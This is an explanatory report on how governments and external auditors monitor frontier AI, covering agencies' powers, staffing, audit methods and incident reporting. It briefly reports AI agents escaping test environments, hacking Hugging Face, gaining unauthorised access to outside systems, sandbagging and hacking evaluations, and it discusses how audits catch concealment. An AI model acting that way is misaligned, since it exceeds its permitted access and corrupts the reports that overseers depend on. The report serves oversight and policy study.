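# How external auditors and incident reporting can help governments monitor frontier AI

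## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and who collects it

To monitor frontier AI, governments need to know what the most capable AI models can do, how well the companies that build them keep them under control, and what harm the models have caused. In Europe and the United States, a few small public offices collect this information. Nearly all of it comes from inside private companies, and the models change every few months. These offices can learn more through audits of the companies by outside organisations and laws that require the companies to report incidents.

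A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a court judgment and helping plan a chemistry experiment. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, the process in which a model learns from data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

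The company that trains a frontier model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is its *developer*. Most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, so other governments are trying to monitor companies outside their territory. Britain is in that position, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

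A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. For instance, testers might give it computer systems with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks into. *Internal deployment* is a developer's own use of a model, often before release and sometimes without any release. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor, and customers and outside researchers cannot observe how it behaves.

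### Five things to find out

A government that wants to keep watch over frontier AI needs five kinds of information.

1. What models can do. Models have already found and exploited software flaws that nobody knew about, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. A government that learns of such a skill early can warn hospitals and banks before attackers have it too.
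2. How well safeguards work. Safeguards include the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the controls that keep an AI agent, a model acting on its own through a computer, inside its permitted bounds. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that it had no "reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).
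3. Whether developers keep to their stated plans. Large developers publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders mostly have to take the results on trust. Safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the company itself or by vendors of its choosing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026).
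4. What happens in internal deployment. The institute's letter also described how developers increasingly use AI to build their next models. In its view this has brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which models improve their successors without human involvement, much closer in recent months. A government that looked only at products on sale would find out about it late.
5. What has gone wrong. California's state government speaks of dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release.

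### Why the developer knows first, and may not tell

The developer has the model before anyone else does, so its engineers run the first capability tests, often during training, and test the safeguards they built. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can learn some of what the developer knows about its capabilities and safeguards by testing the public version. Checking whether the company followed its own plan, or how it deploys the model internally, requires the company's test records, meeting notes and access logs. Who first learns of an incident varies. The victim of a break-in may notice it before the developer does, but may be unable to tell that an AI model was behind it, or whose model it was.

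A company has several reasons to keep this information to itself. A bad test result can delay a release while a competitor goes ahead, and an incident can bring lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Some reasons are more respectable, since a detailed account of a weakness is useful to attackers and training methods are trade secrets. A duty to report whatever it finds also gives a company less reason to look hard for problems.

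It is difficult to judge from outside how much developers hold back, and the record is mixed. They often give US government testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This substantial access lets testers measure the models' underlying capabilities, not just what the safeguards allow. But Cal OES, California's emergency agency, maintains in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, its guide for companies that must report, that not all developers volunteer consistent and sufficient information. The agency is explaining its own law there, so it would be expected to see a need for it. Even if every developer were candid today, a government could not count on that lasting through a bad year or close competition.

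SB 53 deals with the problem by dividing the work. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues call this "trust but verify", an approach that requires someone able to do the verifying.

### Four government offices

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in January 2024, months before the AI Act entered into force. The Office is the only authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models across the EU (OECD database of AI policies, *EU AI Office*, 2026).

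Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023 and is a directorate within a government ministry. It tests frontier models, often before release, and researches their risks and ways to reduce them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for dangers to national security and is the industry's main point of contact with the federal government. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with developers use the name CAISI.

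California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) prepares the state for wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Under SB 53, it also receives AI developers' reports of "critical safety incidents" and regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.

### Who can compel, and who has to ask

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal position. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if its panel of scientific experts raises an alert, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access that extends to source code. If it finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.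 Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

California's SB 53 also compels developers to disclose information, but only the reports and summaries listed in the statute. These go to Cal OES, which has no power under the law to test a model or stop one. State officials think this is too little, and in November 2026 they recommended independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting, and authority for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency. None of these recommendations is law yet. New York and Illinois have also enacted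 frontier AI laws that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They think its access to unreleased models has been under threat, but they also credit its testing before release with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so voluntary cooperation has achieved a good deal. The Commons committee's complaint is that goodwill cannot guarantee this cooperation. A developer may withhold a new model until after release, keep an incident quiet, or carry on as before when the institute disagrees with it about a model's safety.

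*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026). Reynolds argued that because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, Britain might lose access to the technology if it imposed such a rule alone. That risk depends on how much a developer would lose by staying out of Britain. The EU's powers also depend on developers not wanting to lose access to its market, which is much larger than Britain's.

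CAISI also works by agreement with developers. Agreements announced in May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers that let it test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The White House's wider framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. It was completed in August, but a month later the public had still not seen it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

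CAISI is now in a weaker position to share what it learns. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings or keep them from being released. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

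### Evaluation, audit, incident report, investigation

These offices, and the outside organisations that might help them, get their information in four main ways. People often use the names for these methods loosely, and "audit" in particular can mean almost any outside examination of a model.

An *evaluation* gives a model tasks and records how well it performs. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

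An *audit* uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. For example, a developer's published plan might promise a full set of biology tests before staff may use a new model. An auditor could compare the dates in the test records and access logs and find that staff started using the model nine days before the tests began. An audit may include capability evaluations, but testing the model would not have revealed this problem.

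An *incident report* is a developer's account of something that went wrong, which the law requires it to send to a public body. Under SB 53, a developer would have to report to Cal OES if a frontier model escaped its control and someone was injured as a result. What developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

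An *investigation* is an inquiry by a public authority into a particular event or suspected breach. The EU AI Office took a first step toward one when it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face case and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had already judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

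Only an evaluation can reveal a danger before anyone has encountered it. For example, company records won't show that a model can help someone make a pathogen until somebody tries to use it that way. But test scores don't show whether the developer kept its promises or how its staff use the model. Auditors can check this because they review internal records routinely, even when nobody suspects a problem. Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, which may be unrelated to the dangers evaluators test for or the written promises auditors check. An investigation starts only after a harm or breach, but it can establish why it happened and who knew, because an authority with legal powers can demand answers the developer would rather not give and compare them with the victims' accounts.

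## How far government staff fall short

Only a few hundred people work for the EU, US and British offices that track frontier AI. Published staff counts differ because some cover a whole office and others a single unit. Budget figures differ because some leave out temporary funding.

### Staff and money

In June 2026 the EU AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these numbers to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A month later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which appears to be the same unit. Neither source explains the difference, which could come from a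 few departures or a different way of counting support staff.

The safety unit shares enforcement of the AI Act with a unit for regulation and compliance. The two units had 71 people around 1 August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. So about half of the office enforces the law, and about a quarter examines frontier models. The rest have other jobs, such as promoting European AI research in the European Commission's "Excellence in AI and Robotics" unit.

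A hiring round that closed in September 2026 should enlarge the two enforcement units. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 contract posts to fill during 2027, which would bring the units to roughly 110 people if nobody left. But the Commission can cut or postpone the posts, because the 2027 budget was not settled when it advertised them. Contracts run for one year at first and can be extended up to six years. The call also covers lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so it is unclear how many of the 40 will test models.

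Even 110 staff would be fewer than critics have asked for. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An opinion piece in the European Business Review called for more than 200 in the two units, the number Virkkunen had promised for enforcing the EU's law on online platforms. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the office had too few resources for its tasks.

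CAISI in the United States had about $15 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer reported in July that Britain's AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, or just under $90 million. An AP story carried by ABC News in November counted only the $10 million appropriation and put it at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies about $80 million. AISI therefore probably has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

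CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. In August 2025, AISI said it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. If AISI was still that size in July 2026, CAISI had at most about 80 people. CAISI is unlikely to have grown since, because on 30 September 2026 NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

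In 2026, the think tank IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the White House's AI Action Plan. It estimated that a limited version, with basic tests and little contact with industry or foreign partners, would cost $26 million a year, and a version able to do everything in the plan would cost $84 million. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP built its estimates task by task but also compared them with staffing at bodies such as AISI, so the similarity between $84 million and AISI's budget is weak evidence that either figure is right. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors one of the bills to put CAISI into law, has suggested a similar amount, close to $100 million a year.

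### Why the offices stay small

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, and these salaries are good by most European employers' standards, but technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The standard US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Special rules let CAISI pay senior researchers more, but its budget then covers fewer people. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

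Hiring is also slow. EU recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens and pass a standard EU selection test, and there is informal pressure to balance the nationalities of the 27 member states. Applications for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About nineteen months later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. CAISI staff must be US citizens and work in person. AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs and pay more than usual civil service rates, which probably helps explain why it grew faster.

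The offices compete for staff with each other as well as with companies. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, though Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved the other way. These moves don't change the total number of public experts, but the office that loses someone has to start another long search. CAISI has also had departures, according to the AP.

New model releases add work faster than budgets can grow. The White House prepared its $27 million request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP describes as a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Building tests also takes time. Scale AI announced a partnership with CAISI in February 2025, and they published their first joint benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI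 partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes. Developers replaced their leading models several times during those twenty months.

IFP expects that good evaluation suites could run for many years without major updates, so an office could build them first and then move its engineers to other tasks. That depends partly on keeping the questions secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, meaning they score well without having the skill the test should measure. Running a test also takes work, because testers need to try different tools and instructions to find out what a model can do at its best. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

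More staff would not help an office with models it cannot access. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to Mythos in the months before August 2026, according to The Next Web. CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, still lacked access weeks after the model's release. Officials at least knew that Mythos existed, but they may not know about a model that a developer uses only internally. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Brussels learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog. The EU can now legally demand access, but only when it knows what to request.

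### What other industries suggest

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how many public staff AI audits would need by studying nine existing auditing regimes in other industries, eight in the United States and one in the EU. The regimes covered areas including company accounts, medical software, radio devices, large online platforms, the safety of civil aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

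For each audit regime, researchers rated the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information auditors need. They called this combination "criticality". They also rated how far a few firms dominated the market, and recorded who writes the audit rules, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where criticality and market concentration were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of it for radio devices and company accounts.

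To estimate staffing, Stein and colleagues used agency documents to work out how many public employees do audit work in each industry. They divided that number by the industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation, for example, has 1,822 such staff for $63 billion of revenue, or about 29 per billion, which gives roughly 720 for an industry the size of AI. They turned these results into the rough ranges below.

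| Audit regime in the US | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 |
| Company accounts | under 30 | under 30 |

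Stein and colleagues infer that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public staff for AI audits if the risks stay high and a few developers still dominate. That would be several times the 71 people in the EU's enforcement units or the 80 or fewer at CAISI.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. The very high figure for nuclear cybersecurity comes from dividing 36 staff by a market of only about half a billion dollars. Revenue is also a poor measure of audit work. If AI revenue quadrupled, the estimated number of auditors needed would quadruple too, even if the same developers released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry size may not track the demand for audits, and they call their estimate "simplistic". They also counted each public body's staff without measuring whether its audits work, so an understaffed agency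 would count as a normal one.

The low figures in the table have a different problem. For company accounts, Stein and colleagues counted two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who handle appointments and the budget for a separate board that oversees audit firms, but left out the board's own staff. A government that hands AI audits to private firms and supervises them would therefore need more people than the table suggests. Still, the difference between aviation and radio devices is large enough to support the more modest conclusion that a government needs far more technical staff when it examines a complex product itself.

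### A regulator with 40 technical staff

An invented example shows how quickly testing uses up an office's time. The *example regulator* has 40 technical staff, about as many people as the EU's AI safety unit. After holidays, illness and training, each works 44 weeks a year, so together they have 40 × 44 = 1,760 staff-weeks a year (a staff-week is one person's work for a week).

Suppose that developers release 30 frontier models a year and that testing each one takes 60 staff-weeks, for example ten people working for six weeks. Testing them all would take 30 × 60 = 1,800 staff-weeks. The office would be 40 staff-weeks short, or nearly one full-time person, even if its staff did nothing else. Nobody would have time to look into an incident, pursue a suspected breach or develop a new test.

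The number of releases is a guess, but it has some basis, since Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models. Those were models available for testing, rather than one year's releases. The next table changes one assumption at a time, and its figures are also invented.

| Assumption | Staff-weeks available | Staff-weeks needed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,760 | 1,800 | −40 |
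| 42 working weeks a year, not 44 | 1,680 | 1,800 | −120 |
| 50 staff, not 40 | 2,200 | 1,800 | +400 |
| 40 releases a year, not 30 | 1,760 | 2,400 | −640 |
| 20 staff-weeks per test, not 60 | 1,760 | 600 | +1,160 |
| 200 staff-weeks per test, not 60 | 1,760 | 6,000 | −4,240 |

The time needed for one test matters most of the four assumptions, because it could easily be three times too high or too low. A 10 percent change in any of the four moves the balance by about 180 staff-weeks, but the other three are less likely to be far wrong. The working year hardly varies, and an office knows how many staff it has. The number of releases is less certain, because it depends partly on whether small updates count as new models.

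Stein and colleagues also estimated the work of auditing a single model. Automated benchmarks take one to three staff-weeks. Having experts try to get dangerous help from a model could take 10 to 100 staff-months if the risks prove high. They give the same range for each of three other kinds of test, such as studies of how people use the model. Adding the lowest figure for every part of a thorough evaluation gives about 46 staff-months, or roughly 200 staff-weeks. At that depth, the example regulator could test only eight models a year, and it would need 136 people to test all 30.

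These estimates date from early 2024, and better automation may have reduced the work since then. A regulator could also leave some of the studies to others. It will probably test a few models in depth and check the rest quickly, so for most models it would have to rely on what the developer or someone else reports.

### What a deadline does to a compulsory test

Making tests compulsory does not solve the staff shortage, and a deadline can hide it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that developers could go ahead if it failed to finish in time. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

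If the example regulator has four weeks to test each model, its 40 staff can do 160 staff-weeks of work in that time, enough for two full tests and two-thirds of another. If three developers submit models in the same month, either one model goes on sale before its test is finished or all three get a shorter test, even though every developer has formally complied with the law. A developer that expects a bad result could also gain by answering questions slowly, unless the four weeks start only once the testers have everything they need.

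The law could instead forbid developers from releasing a model until the regulator has finished reviewing it. A staff shortage would then delay releases, giving companies a reason to want a well-funded regulator. But the regulator would face heavy pressure to approve models quickly, and customers would wait longer for useful products. Anthropic's proposal comes closer to this approach than OpenAI's, since the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

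Even with more staff, governments could not complete every test, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far a model can improve its successors. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to develop those methods later. Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government might assess them faster and more independently than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. That is plausible for an annual check of five companies, but less plausible for 30 models a year, unless the government pays for a much larger office than any that exists now.

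### Why good tests may change nothing

CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that a monitoring body needs stable leadership as well as staff. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the reason was Burns's ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. The next head, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, became acting head while keeping his own job.

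In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House that month to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that its findings help researchers and help companies avoid insecure Chinese models. NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and Scale published the DualChem results itself. But outsiders can no longer count on seeing what CAISI finds when it tests an American model.

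CAISI also had little say in the government's biggest decisions about frontier models in the first half of the year. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, and that Fall was briefed on its technical capabilities. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No federal agency or developer has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

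Some of the work has moved to other agencies. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. This is defensible because the National Security Agency, whose expertise Budd praises in the letter, knows far more about hacking than a small research center does. But classified results are of little use to a hospital or a state government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

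Like CAISI, AISI has no regulatory powers, but it seems to have more influence. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI's larger staff may explain much of that difference. Staffing doesn't explain how the US government handled Mythos, because CAISI had already tested the model and officials could have used the results.

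## How an outside audit of an AI developer works

An external auditor can do some of the testing that government offices have no time for, and can check company records that those offices rarely see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a detailed plan for such audits. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, they concluded that full auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, because most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary customers. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, but the paper also openly describes what each kind of audit would miss.

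METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has come closest to the audits Brundage and colleagues describe, though it calls its work reviews and risk assessments, not audits. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels.

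### Scope and standard

An audit starts with an agreement about its scope. The developer describes its models, products and past incidents, and the auditor proposes which risks to examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend covering four kinds: deliberate misuse, behaviour that nobody intended, theft of or tampering with the company's systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The two sides then set out in writing which models and departments the auditor will look at, for how long, and what it may publish. (Who should choose and pay the auditor is a question of its own.)

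An audit's scope can be too narrow or go out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. By the time METR published its reviews of the report, in October and November, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report did not cover.

The auditor also needs a standard to compare the developer with, such as the developer's own safety framework, a law or common industry practice. From this standard, the auditor lists claims that evidence could show to be true or false. This step fails if the claims are too vague.

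In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks this is the normal situation for loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. Companies describe their precautions in general terms, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its overseers. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have outside investigators look for new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

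The objection is strong against a claim like "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", a step in the argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The objection is much weaker against a claim that an auditor can settle by checking company records, such as that safety tests came before internal use.

### Access

The auditor now asks for models, documents and people to interview. With *black-box* access, it can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some inside information, such as samples of the training logs. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Auditors may also need a version of the model without safeguards, like those US government testers often get. They may need internal risk assessments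 and records of decisions too.

A developer can refuse an auditor's request, answer it slowly or hand over only the documents that make it look good. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

Developers sometimes don't know what their own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. They might not have found it then if they hadn't been preparing material for an outsider.

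### Testing and interviews

Auditors can repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations to see whether they get the same results. They can also *red-team* the model, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour in ways that standard tests do not cover. They can check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. Interviews help them find out whether staff follow the written policies when making decisions. By the end of this step, the auditor should have evidence for or against each claim on its list.

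Test scores can be too low or too high. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It may also cheat to score higher. METR found that in some apparently successful runs of very long tasks, the AI agent had hacked the evaluation instead of doing the work.

Interviews and staff surveys also have weaknesses. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated this as very loose evidence, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. The two numbers measure different things, since someone who writes code much faster may still have to wait days for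 a training run.

### From draft to follow-up

The auditor uses its evidence to draft a report that states its conclusions, its confidence in them and its assumptions. The developer reads the draft and can correct factual errors. It may also press for milder conclusions, and an auditor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. One protection is to publish a record of the changes. METR's March 2026 review and its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk reports include appendices on how the original and updated versions differ.

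The developer also checks the draft for secrets and marks passages to remove, or *redact*. Redaction can protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from attackers, but a company could also use it to hide embarrassing findings. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read Anthropic's unredacted report and assessed the passages that the company planned to withhold. This gave readers of the public version an outside opinion that the cuts were reasonable.

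Brundage and colleagues suggest that the developer's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full audit, while the public gets a redacted version or a summary. Readers of the public version may mistake a narrow finding for general approval. A headline writer could easily turn "We found no sign that this model can carry out new kinds of cyberattack" into "auditors say the company is safe".

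In the follow-up, the auditor looks at what the company has changed and updates its conclusions. METR reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report and then a revised version dated 3 March. It promised another review if the final public version contained changes that affected its opinion. But a company can correct its report without fixing the weakness the report describes, and METR has no power to make the company fix it.

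Even a sound audit finding may stay accurate for only a few weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that findings expire when their main assumptions are no longer true. They also recommend checking management and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for things that change from day to day.

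### Four levels of assurance

An audit's reliability depends on what the auditors saw and how long they had. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months. Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Skills that take expert effort to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
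| AAL-2: moderate | Several months or more. Grey-box access, logs, safety documents, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Carelessness, selective use of good test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years. White-box access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs, important false statements | Tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
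| AAL-4: very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. A dishonest developer could pass an audit at either level. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, where inspectors have to expect cheating. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might eventually help the United States and China check whether the other was keeping an agreement on AI safety.

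They recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet technically possible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments. One obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably account for all of a company's computing power, so auditors cannot rule out a secret training run.

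Some developers have since given auditors more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like" access to the company. That access resembles AAL-2 and in some respects goes beyond it. But in the study of research speed that METR had begun in August, Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records, test scores and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

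### What a test of one model misses

An accurate test of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company that made it, partly because a developer has many models at once, including experimental versions, versions for particular customers and tools for its own staff. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it called "Model 2", which it used only internally, so an outsider who tested every Claude model on sale that month would have missed it.

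An AI product can also become more dangerous when the developer changes the software around the model, for example by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. Safeguards that work separately can fail in combination. A user might also get around a model's refusal to plan a cyberattack by asking for help with each step in a separate chat.

Security weaknesses may lie outside the product, as when a company defends its public service well but stores its model weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, so good results from testing the public service would offer little reassurance. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

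Auditors therefore need to study a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. If the records do not account for all the computing power the company used, it may not have disclosed a training run, or its bookkeeping may just be poor. Auditors might learn from staff interviews that managers often waive a safety check before a deadline. However, a company-wide audit is slower and more intrusive, and it does not replace technical tests.

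### METR's assessment of four companies

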